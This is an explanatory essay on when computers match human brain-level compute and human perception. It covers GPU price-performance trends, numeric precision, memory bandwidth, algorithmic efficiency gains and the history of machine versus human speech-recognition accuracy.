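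The card has 544 units called Tensor Cores, which only multiply small grids of numbers and add up the results. Each unit can do 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.545 billion cycles a second. Counting each multiplication or addition as one operation, the card's top speed is 1.076 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which matches NVIDIA's published figure. It was probably the first card at about $1,000 to pass 10¹⁴ operations a second. NVIDIA had not put Tensor Cores in a gaming card before, and its best gaming card of the previous year reached about a tenth of that speed.

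This works out to a doubling every 14 months from 500 MIPS in 1998, which is close to the fast end of the table. However, $999 bought only the card, which needs a computer. If the whole machine cost $2,000, a $1,000 machine was still one doubling away.

Graphics cards met the requirements for human vision earlier, without special units. A card that sold for $649 in June 2015 did 6.1 × 10¹² ordinary operations a second, six times Moravec's older requirement for the human visual system. The GTX 1080 Ti, sold for $699 in March 2017, did 1.13 × 10¹³, just above the newer requirement of 10⁷ MIPS, or 10¹³ instructions a second. The worked example puts the date for meeting the newer requirement between 2012 and 2027.

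### Which operations count

The 2018 date holds only for one kind of arithmetic. Computers store numbers in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. A 32-bit number is good to about seven decimal digits and a 16-bit number to about three. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them at once. NVIDIA gives these peak speeds for the same card:

| Arithmetic | Operations per second | Compared with 10¹⁴ |
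|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary | 1.34 × 10¹³ | 13% |
| 16-bit, ordinary | 2.69 × 10¹³ | 27% |
| 16-bit grids, totals kept in 32 bits | 5.38 × 10¹³ | 54% |
| 16-bit grids, totals kept in 16 bits | 1.08 × 10¹⁴ | 108% |
| 8-bit grids, whole numbers | 2.15 × 10¹⁴ | 215% |
| 4-bit grids, whole numbers | 4.30 × 10¹⁴ | 430% |

The card's highest speed in the table is 32 times its lowest, a difference of five doublings. In 32-bit arithmetic, the card was nearly three doublings short of 10¹⁴. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years, that gap would close in about 2026. *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2020) found a slower rate, a factor of ten every 17 years, which would close it in about 2034. It also found a factor of ten every 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and every 5 years for 16-bit operations that combine multiplication and addition.

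Precision can change the direction of the trend. Between the 2017 card and the 2018 card, 32-bit speed per dollar fell by 17%, but a program that could switch from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit grids got more than six times the speed per dollar. Part of the measured progress therefore comes from a one-time switch to shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a well-known claim of very rapid progress in graphics chips, for comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones. They think it implausible that such gains can continue. Their own 16-bit trend has a milder form of the same problem, because it uses 32-bit speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits.

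The right row of the table for a brain depends on how much precision it needs and what kind of code it runs. Moravec assumed that a connection between neurons stores about one byte, or 8 bits, and on that view 32-bit arithmetic is more exact than matching a brain requires. NVIDIA offers the 8-bit and 4-bit modes for running trained networks that can tolerate rounding. Ordinary code, with many different steps and few large grids of numbers, has to use the top rows. The choice of row matters less with Grace's conversion of Moravec's figure to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, because on the 2.46-year trend $1,000 buys that speed in 32-bit arithmetic by about 2021.

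### Peak speed and achieved speed

All these speeds are peaks, calculated from the chip's design by assuming that every unit is busy on every clock cycle. Real programs run slower, by an amount that depends on the software, the structure of the task and how quickly data arrives. Epoch AI and Del Sozzo et al. both use peaks because no single test covers chips from such a long period.

Moravec based his requirement on the instructions that robot-vision programs actually carried out, so it should be compared with a card's achieved speed rather than its peak. If a program runs at a quarter of the peak, the date moves back by two doublings, or more than three years at Epoch AI's recent rate. On the RTX 2080 Ti, such a program would get about 2.7 × 10¹³ operations a second from the tensor cores at 16-bit precision.

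### Moving the data

Processors most often fall short of their peak speed because they have to wait for data. *Memory bandwidth* is the rate at which data moves between a chip and its main memory. For the RTX 2080 Ti it is 616 billion bytes a second, or 308 billion 16-bit numbers. To sustain 1.08 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the card has to use each number it fetches about 350 times.

A vision network applies the same small set of weights at thousands of points in a picture, so it can fetch each weight once and reuse it. At the other extreme, a program that uses each weight it fetches for only one multiplication and one addition gets about 6 × 10¹¹ operations a second from the card, or 0.6% of its peak. That would still be hundreds of times what Deep Speech 2 needs to follow one speaker, so limited memory bandwidth gives little reason to push back the early dates for a single task in hearing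 or vision.

Memory matters far more for a whole brain. Moravec's rule of one megabyte of memory for each MIPS means that a computer can run through its entire memory in about a second, which he called "a nice human interval". He estimated that a human brain needs 10⁸ megabytes. The $999 card of 2018 had about 11,000 megabytes, nearly 9,000 times too little. Even with enough memory attached, it would have taken 162 seconds to read all of it once. The card therefore matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed but was more than seven doublings short of the bandwidth needed to read that memory in a second.

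Across NVIDIA's data-centre chips, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, while memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 8%, doubling every nine years. At that rate, $1,000 would not buy enough bandwidth to read all of Moravec's 10⁸ megabytes every second until about 2086. If a program needed only a tenth of the connections in any one second, the date would be about thirty years earlier. These dates are weak forecasts, because engineers can keep data in small, fast memories on the chip or spread it over many chips, but they show how much Carlsmith leaves out by assuming adequate memory and data movement. Moravec acknowledged that machines for processing sound and video need far less memory relative to their speed, which is another reason to expect computers to match human perception before other human abilities.

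### What $1,000 buys now

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so that readers can compare chips with different precisions. Dividing by 16 converts the estimate to 16-bit operations, about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ a second for $1,000. A Google chip was the best value, at 2.2 × 10¹⁴, but that figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturers, not what an outside customer would be charged.

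The average is slightly below the peak speed of the gaming card that cost $999 seven years earlier. Progress continued in between, and NVIDIA's newest chip in the series gives about 37 times as much speed per dollar as its data-centre chip of 2016. But data-centre chips cost more because they carry large profit margins and use a faster, more expensive kind of memory, so their buyers pay for bandwidth as well as arithmetic. Nobody can buy $1,000 worth of one, either, since a single H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, still cost about $26,000 in 2025.

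If computing power per dollar starts at the 2025 average and doubles every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in about 2032 and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ in about 2037. With Epoch AI's range of doubling times, the date for Kurzweil's figure could fall between 2035 and 2041. In 2025, about $11,000 could already buy Carlsmith's figure.

Gaming cards have instead become more expensive in 2026. In November 2025, $1,000 bought an RTX 5080, but about four months later it bought only the next model down, according to Tom's Hardware's *$1,000 bought an RTX 5080 in November 2025*. Stockton (2026) reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* that the RTX 5080 cost $2,000 by late October 2026. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that the prices of graphics cards in general had risen by 35% in three months. When a card doubles in price without getting faster,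 its price-performance halves, which cancels about 1.7 years of progress at the recent rate for AI chips. The trends in the table don't include these price increases, because Del Sozzo and colleagues use launch prices and Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025.

### Putting probabilities on the date

With so many uncertain inputs, one can also attach a range to each and work out the range of dates. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), last updated in May 2020, does this for hardware that performs as many operations per second as a brain at no greater cost than a person. It uses three inputs:

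- **Human-level price-performance:** 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. This is AI Impacts' range for the brain, 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, divided by the $2.6 million budget it derived from wages.
- **Price-performance in 2017:** 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar.
- **Growth:** 16% to 78% a year, from the slow recent trend to the fast older one.

With these inputs, the dating formula gives dates from 14 years before 2017, at the most favourable prices, to 41 years after it, at the least favourable. Both extremes use the slow growth rate, which puts the date further from 2017 whether computers have already reached the required power or have yet to reach it. With growth of 78% a year, the same prices give a range of only about 3 years before 2017 to 11 years after.

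The extremes of every input are unlikely to occur together, so AI Impacts repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each one. That gave a range from 14 years before to 22 years after. A much wider set of brain estimates stretched it to between 31 years before and 99 years after. AI Impacts gave the narrower set 60% of the weight and the wider set 40%, and settled on these probabilities:

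| When human-level hardware arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Already arrived | 30% |
| By 2040 | 45% |
| After 2040 | 25% |

AI Impacts had little confidence in these numbers. Its narrower range for the brain comes from comparing communication in brains and supercomputers, and does not account for the chance that this method is wrong. Much of the 25% comes from the very high brain estimates in the wider set, and new information about prices cannot rule those estimates out.

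The 30% is now too low. Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹⁰ 16-bit operations a second per dollar, close to the top of the range of 0.4 × 10¹⁰ to 13 × 10¹⁰ that AI Impacts thought human-level hardware would need. At that price, $2.6 million buys 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, more than 2,000 times Moravec's requirement for the whole brain.

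## How much does better software bring the date forward?

The dates so far assume that the computation a task requires stays fixed while computers get cheaper. Better programs lower that requirement. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. To measure it, researchers choose a test and a score, then track how much computation each year's most efficient program needs to reach that score. Each time the requirement halves, computers need one fewer doubling in power to meet it.

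### Training an image classifier, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They took their fixed score from AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right category for 79.1% of the test pictures. They trained later networks from scratch, using publicly available code, and counted the operations each needed to reach that score.

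Training AlexNet in 2012 took 90 passes through 1.28 million pictures. Recognizing a picture takes AlexNet 0.77 billion operations, and training on it takes three times as many, so the total was 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, reached the same accuracy in 4 passes, at 0.39 billion operations a picture before the same tripling, or 6 × 10¹⁵ in total. That is 44 times fewer, and Hernandez and Brown estimate that the number of operations needed halved every 16 months. A doubling of hardware efficiency every two years would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

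| Network | Passes needed | Operations per picture | Saving in training | Saving per picture when running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 billion | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 billion | 4.3 times | None (2.6 times more) |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11 | 0.57 billion | 11 times | 1.35 times |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 24 | 0.14 billion | 21 times | 5.5 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 billion | 44 times | 2 times |

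The factor of 44 depends on some incidental choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its training had stopped there, the reduction in computation would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which the later networks adjusted their settings, which often improved those networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. But their method leaves out whatever progress made AlexNet possible. Nobody knows how much computation the methods of 2011 would have needed to reach 79.1%, and the amount may be extremely large.

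### A rate fitted to many networks

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, avoided choosing a single score. They collected published results for over a hundred ImageNet classifiers and fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on computation, the number of training pictures and the year. The part for computation is:

**effective compute (as a logarithm) = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute)**

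Doubling the training compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. Better methods add 0.159 a year, which is equivalent to doubling the compute every 0.107 ÷ 0.159 years, or eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on many resampled versions of their data and got an average of nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months.

They also showed that the rate depends strongly on the score. According to their fitted equation, the computation needed for 60% accuracy on the first guess halves every 7.7 months. For 84% it halves every 5.4 months, and for 88% about every 20 days. Older methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of computation, so the first methods that could reach it appear to need far less. A halving time for human-level accuracy would be distorted in the same way if earlier methods could barely reach that level.

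### A few inventions, better data and scale

Most newer measurements concern language models. For vision, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still uses the nine-month estimate from 2022.

The language estimates disagree widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists ranges from 1.1 to 300 times less training compute each year for the same capability. Its author's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times.

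Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced these gains. They removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change of network type, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so some of them overlapped.

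They then trained models of different sizes. Within their experiments, the advantage of the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, over the older LSTM type grew from 8-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives 352-fold. In their reconstruction, the Transformer and a better balance between network size and training data account for 88% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. But the extrapolation covers several powers of ten. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, they estimate a total saving of about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware.

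This matters for perception because vision and speech networks are often small, so a rate measured on the largest language models probably overstates their gains. The 44-fold saving in vision does not have this problem, since even AlexNet took less than 10¹⁸ operations to train. Scale still matters for some vision methods, however. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature Transformer for images performed poorly with only as much computation as a 1989 network for reading digits. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, who found that Transformers benefit more than LSTMs from extra computation when modelling the sounds of speech.

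Some of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models on combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, which halves the computing power needed about every 18 months. Patel and Han did not test images or sound.

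### Running the finished network

Moravec's and Kurzweil's requirements are for running a system, and reducing the compute used to train it does not necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it. GoogLeNet took less than a quarter of AlexNet's training compute but used 2.6 times as many operations per picture. EfficientNet-b0 reduced training compute 44-fold by needing 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per picture. Only the reduction in operations per picture makes the finished network take less compute to run, and it amounts to one halving in seven years.

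Networks designed to use little compute when running did better. Hernandez and Brown report that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times less running compute after five years, a halving every 15 months. This figure is probably for a smaller version of ShuffleNet than the one in the table. The table's version used 5.5 times less, a halving about every two years. They also found that EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50, a 2015 network more accurate than AlexNet, with a tenth of the running compute after three and a half years, a halving every 13 months. Hernandez and Brown thought training and running efficiency might improve at similar rates, but they had very few measurements of running compute.

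In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices as a stand-in for the compute needed to run language models. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on tests of science and mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the most cost-effective models. They attribute about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. As in vision, the rate depended on the score. On the science test, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

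Another way to reduce running compute is *distillation*, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and took 3% as much computation to train. If running compute falls in line with the number of parameters, users save 40%, which is less than one halving. The 3% figure is misleading on its own because it excludes the computation needed to train BERT first.

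A developer can also reduce the compute a network needs to run by using more compute in training, for instance by training a smaller network for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts running compute roughly tenfold. This is a one-off reduction, so a forecaster shouldn't project it as an annual rate.

### Adding software to the dating formula

Suppose price-performance doubles every *d* years and the requirement halves every *h* years. After *t* years, the same budget buys 2^(t/d) times as much computing power, and the task needs 2^(t/h) times less of it. The two gains multiply, so the doublings add:

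**doublings closed per year = 1/d + 1/h**

**years needed = size of the gap in doublings ÷ (1/d + 1/h)**

Hernandez and Brown combined hardware and software in the same way. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the computation used for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and got a 7.5-million-fold effective increase.

With *d* = 2 years and *h* = 16 months (4/3 years), the gap closes by 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 doublings a year. The effective doubling time is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 years. The gap of 17.6 doublings between a $1,000 computer of 1998 and Moravec's figure for the brain then closes in 14 years instead of 35.

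| Time for the requirement to halve | Where the rate comes from | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Fixed requirement | 35 | 2033 |
| 8 years | Language-model inventions that help equally at every scale (2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023) | 28 | 2026 |
| 25 months | Erdil and Besiroglu, slow end | 18 | 2016 |
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown | 14 | 2012 |
| 9 months | Erdil and Besiroglu, average | 10 | 2008 |
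| 4 months | Erdil and Besiroglu, fast end | 5 | 2003 |

Fast software progress also makes the hardware trend less important. If the requirement halves every 16 months, a hardware doubling time of one year instead of two brings the date forward by only four years, compared with nearly 18 if the requirement stays fixed.

All these halving times come from 2012 or later, so applying them from 1998 assumes that earlier progress was equally fast. More importantly, no program in 1998 did the brain's work at any speed, so there was no working program whose computing needs could start to halve.

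### Counting the same gain twice

Moravec's (1998) estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain already assumes good software, since *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* gives it for "very efficient programs". Suppose the first program to match the brain needs 10 billion MIPS, and ten years of improvements reduce that to Moravec's 100 million. A forecaster who starts from 100 million MIPS and then lowers it for the same improvements counts them twice and gets a date that is too early.

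Software could improve beyond what Moravec assumed, but his method limits how much. If a program must spend at least one of his 100 instructions on each edge or movement it detects, better code can reduce the computation by at most a factor of 100, or 6.6 halvings. If each halving takes 16 months, software would reach this limit in about nine years, and hardware would have to supply the other 11 doublings. With a two-year doubling time, the $1,000 computer would then arrive in 2020 instead of 2012.

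This calculation assumes that the rest of the brain's work has the same limit as edge detection, but nobody knows whether it does. A program can also save more computation by skipping parts of the image. Training may have far more room for improvement than running the trained program. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a rough theoretical estimate that one highly accurate ImageNet network could have been trained with about ten billion times less computation.

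Double counting is less of a risk when the requirement comes from a working program. ResNet-50 uses 3.86 billion operations per picture, so sorting ten pictures a second takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. EfficientNet-b0 reached the same accuracy in 2019 with a tenth as many operations, and a forecaster can fairly reduce ResNet-50's requirement by that much, provided the count of software gains starts in 2015. But a $649 graphics card of 2015 already had a peak speed roughly a hundred times what ResNet-50 needed. The improvement therefore did little to bring forward the date when a $1,000 computer could do the task, and mainly allowed smaller and cheaper devices to do it too.

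### From one test to perception in general

ImageNet may be an unusually favourable case. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that they measured tasks with heavy investment and widely recognised progress, and that they are unsure how far their results apply to other tasks. Even their own examples vary. The training compute needed to match a 2014 translation system fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months.

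Studies of ordinary algorithms suggest slower progress. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson, who found little or no improvement in about half of the algorithm families they examined. Hernandez and Brown describe an earlier survey by Grace of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, where gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If that held for perception and hardware doubled every two years, the gap of 17.6 doublings would close in 18 to 23 years, between 2016 and 2021. Grace thought even these rates were probably optimistic, because fields with good measurements and fast progress attract the most attention.

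None of these studies measured how much computing power a program needs to see or hear as broadly as a person does. To measure how fast that amount falls, researchers would need a fixed test of general perception and at least two programs, from different years, that pass it.

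## When did computers match people at recognising speech?

In 2016, Microsoft announced that its program transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. IBM then tested more careful transcribers, who beat the program. By about 2024, the best programs could match or beat ordinary listeners in several kinds of background noise. In 2025, listeners still did better when people talked over one another, and in at least some echoing rooms.

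Most of these comparisons use the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

### The gap in 1997

*Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) collected the best published results for people and machines on the same or similar recordings. Machines usually made about ten times as many errors.

| What the speakers said | Error, people | Error, machines |
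|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of whole strings wrong) | 0.009% | 0.72% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% |
| Queries to a naval database | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Newspaper sentences with car noise | about 1% | 12.8% |
| Business news, close microphone | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| Business news, cheap microphone | 0.8% | about 24% |
| Telephone conversations | 4% | 43% |

Both columns make performance look better than it usually is. Lippmann used the best machine for each kind of speech, and no single machine did so well on all of them. In the human tests, some experimenters let people replay recordings, corrected their spelling or took a majority vote of three listeners. On the business news, voting cut the human error rate from 1.9% to 0.5%.

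Machines did badly partly because they could not tell similar sounds apart. In one experiment, people got 2% of the words wrong when they heard nonsense sentences, in which context gave almost no clue to the next word. A recogniser with a 1,000-word vocabulary got 17% wrong when it had to treat every word as equally likely.

Computers made more errors on casual speech than on speech read aloud. When speakers held a conversation and later read out a transcript of it, one recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversation and 28.8% in the reading.

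### Forecasts that did not start from the brain

People had been predicting useful speech recognition for decades. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Bell and Gray (1997) recall a panel of experts who said in 1969 that computers with voice input or output would be in common use by 1978 at the latest. Gordon Bell, a computer designer, had given up speech research in 1960 because he thought useful progress would take 20 years, and it took almost twice that long.

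Bell and his Microsoft colleague Jim Gray nonetheless predicted speech-controlled computers for 2001. By 2010, they expected speech input and output to be available in everything with electronics, including toys and watches. They admitted that Bell's past forecasts for speech recognition had been too optimistic, while his hardware forecasts had usually been too cautious. They expected computers to handle speech before they were as powerful as a brain. They quoted an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain and thought computers could reach it by 2047.

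In *What Next?*, a lecture on long-term research goals, Gray (1999) listed "Hear as well as a native speaker" without giving a date. He reported that programs recognised about 95% of words from a speaker they had been trained on, using a good microphone, and that the error rate was falling by about 10% a year. At that rate, the error rate on telephone conversations, which was 43% in 1995, would have fallen to 5.9% in about 2014.

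That would have been a good forecast. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports error rates of 43% in 1995, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015, and Microsoft reached 5.8% in 2016. The error rate fell by an average of 9% a year over the whole period, but by only about 6% a year between 2004 and 2015. The comparison is rough because the test calls changed.

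Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, asked how much recorded speech a program would have to learn from. In one set of results for broadcast news, the error fell from 26.4% with 8 hours of training speech to 21.0% with 140 hours, or about four percentage points for every tenfold increase. Moore extended that trend and estimated that an error close to zero would take 3 million to 10 million hours. Another set of results gave 600,000 to 800,000 hours. He estimated that a person hears about 150,000 hours of speech by the age of 80, so a machine would need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech.

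Moore concluded that researchers needed better methods rather than more data, but they ended up using both. Microsoft trained its 2016 system to recognise the sounds of telephone speech using only about 2,000 hours of recordings. OpenAI trained Whisper, a recogniser released in 2022, on 680,000 hours, and a later version, large-v3, on over 500 years of speech, or about 4.4 million hours. The two Whisper totals fall within Moore's two ranges, but Whisper still makes mistakes, and a straight-line trend in the error rate could not have continued to zero.

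By 2016 the forecasts were shorter. In April that year, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said computers could be better than people at seeing, hearing and language in five to ten years (2021 to 2026), according to BigDATAwire's *AI to Surpass Human Perception in 5 to 10 Years, Zuckerberg Says*. In a survey the same year, Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when a machine would transcribe speech with a variety of accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person could. The median answer was about eight years, or 2024.

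### Read speech and telephone calls, 2015 to 2017

Baidu's Deep Speech 2, the recogniser in Drexler's comparison, beat people on read speech in 2015. On a standard set of newspaper sentences it got about 3.6% of the words wrong, while workers hired online got 5.0% wrong. In real background noise the workers did better, with an error rate of about 12% compared with the program's 22%. The result on read speech also depended on who was listening, since the people in Lippmann's comparison had error rates of only 1% to 2.6% on sentences from the same newspaper, although some had help with spelling.

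Telephone conversations were a harder test. In October 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported testing Microsoft's system on two sets of American calls that researchers had shared since 2000 (*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*). Strangers discuss an assigned topic in the Switchboard calls, while friends and relatives talk about whatever they like in the CallHome calls.

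To measure human performance, Microsoft included the calls in the weekly batch of audio it sent to a transcription company, without telling the transcribers it was a test. One person typed each passage and another corrected it. The program made slightly fewer errors than they did on both sets, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought the human error rates looked too high, so they repeated the measurement in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). The transcription company they used knew about the experiment. It chose three transcribers with good records, taught them the conventions of the official transcripts and had a senior colleague check their work.

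| Transcriber | Error on calls between strangers | Error on calls between friends and family |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription company | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers before checking | 5.3% to 6.1% | 6.9% to 8.7% |
| IBM's best transcriber after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On calls between strangers, both programs did better than the weakest of IBM's three transcribers before the transcripts were checked, and worse than the best after checking. On family calls, all three transcribers did better than both programs, even before their work was checked. Saon and colleagues called parity on those calls "a distant dream".

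### Why the human error rate was in dispute

For years, researchers had cited 4% as the human error rate in transcribing telephone conversations. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, traced this figure to Lippmann, whose only source was a personal communication. In better-documented measurements on similar calls, very careful transcribers produced transcripts that differed from each other by 4.1% to 4.5%. With quick transcription, the difference was 9.6%.

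Stolcke and Droppo, who worked at Microsoft, defended its measurement of human error as the standard of ordinary professional work. They estimated that IBM's transcribers and checker had listened to the audio 12 to 18 times in all. IBM also picked its best transcriber using scores on the test itself, which makes people look slightly more accurate than they would be on new calls. More transcribers, or a chance to discuss difficult words, would presumably lower the human error further, so there is no natural level of effort at which to measure it.

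Differences in context may explain much of the disagreement about family calls. Microsoft gave its transcribers short, separate pieces of one side of a conversation, the same as its program received. IBM's transcribers apparently had the whole conversation, which helps with unfamiliar names and ways of speaking. Microsoft's transcribers also left out many more words. On the family calls they omitted "I" 73 times, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber.

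IBM also noted that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test calls between strangers appeared in the training recordings, so the programs might have memorised their voices. When Stolcke and Droppo checked this, their program's error rate was 5.9% for the familiar speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones. But the human transcribers, who had never trained on any of the voices, showed a similar gap, with error rates of 6.0% and 7.7%. This suggests that the new speakers were simply harder to understand, though four is a very small sample.

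People and the program made similar mistakes. Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors at a speech-processing conference a correct transcript next to one by a person and one by the program, and asked them to tell the person's from the program's. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. The program's one distinctive weakness was that it often confused "uh", which speakers use to show they haven't finished, with "uh-huh", which listeners use to show the speaker should go on.

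Microsoft's result therefore shows that its system matched routine professional transcription of short pieces of conversation in 2016, but not that it matched the best that people can do, especially on family calls.

### Noise and accents

Clear telephone calls leave out most of what makes listening difficult. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, improved the results in harder conditions. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI compared Whisper with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. The four services that used only people did better than Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point. The fifth, where people worked with a computer's help, did better by 1.15 points.

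Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested Whisper and an older Meta system against native British listeners. They added static or pub noise at several volumes, and some speakers wore cotton face masks. Whisper large-v3 did significantly better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they tied, according to UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. The sentences were hard to predict and came without context, so Whisper's results did not come just from predicting likely words.

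De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found a larger gap in *Too Good to Be True*, a listening test in which 20 people transcribed English recordings of about 11 seconds each. In the noisy versions, the speech ranged from slightly quieter than the noise to ten times as powerful. People got 85.6% of the words right. Whisper Large v3 Turbo, a slimmed-down version of large-v3, got 94.1%, and Parakeet, a smaller recogniser, got 95.0%.

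These listeners were not especially accurate, getting 4.9% of the words wrong even without noise, several times the error rate of some of Lippmann's listeners. They could also mark a passage as incomprehensible, while the programs tended to guess. Even so, noise raised the listeners' error rate by nearly ten percentage points and Parakeet's by only two. In Lippmann's time, noise had raised machines' error rates far more than people's.

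Average accuracy can hide bizarre failures. Whisper sometimes repeats the same words over and over, and in the worst case it added so many that its word accuracy was −2,061%. De Oliveira and colleagues counted such results as zero so that they would not dominate the average. UZH News reports that listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment, but Whisper was more likely to finish the sentence with something completely wrong. Fluent but invented text can be harder to spot than a gap, even though the error rate may be the same.

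Neither people nor computers are clearly better at recognising foreign-accented speech. In *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, Kim, Chernyak and colleagues tested four recognisers on second-language speech in noise. Only Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, and its answers differed a great deal from theirs, especially in loud noise. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), Whisper recognises accented speech well, but its accuracy varies with the speaker's first language.

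Results also vary from one program to another. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared how well people and programs picked out licence-plate numbers from damaged radio messages, a task where context is little help. People beat Google's recogniser under every type of damage, but Whisper beat people on one type of radio encoding when the gaps in the signal were short.

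### Where people still do better

By 2026, the best program had an error rate of about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026). In 2005, the best programs had error rates of 20% to 30%. People still did better in several situations.

Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, gave Whisper the kind of test doctors use to diagnose hearing loss. They measured how loud speech must be, relative to noise, for a listener to recognise half the words. With unpredictable American English sentences and no echo, the largest Whisper model performed like a person with mild hearing loss. In echoing rooms, it needed speech at least 5.9 decibels louder than people did, or about four times as powerful. But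 they tested the rooms only in German, and switching from English to German had already raised the level Whisper needed by 4.9 decibels, so much of the gap may come from the language.

When two people talk at once, a program often transcribes only the louder one, while human transcribers usually get both right. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports this for recordings made around small children, where interruptions are common.

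*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compares automatic and human transcripts of 599 clips from ordinary American radio broadcasts. The automatic transcripts differed from the human ones in 5.14% of words. When a second person transcribed 100 of the clips, the two human transcripts differed in 2.57% of words.

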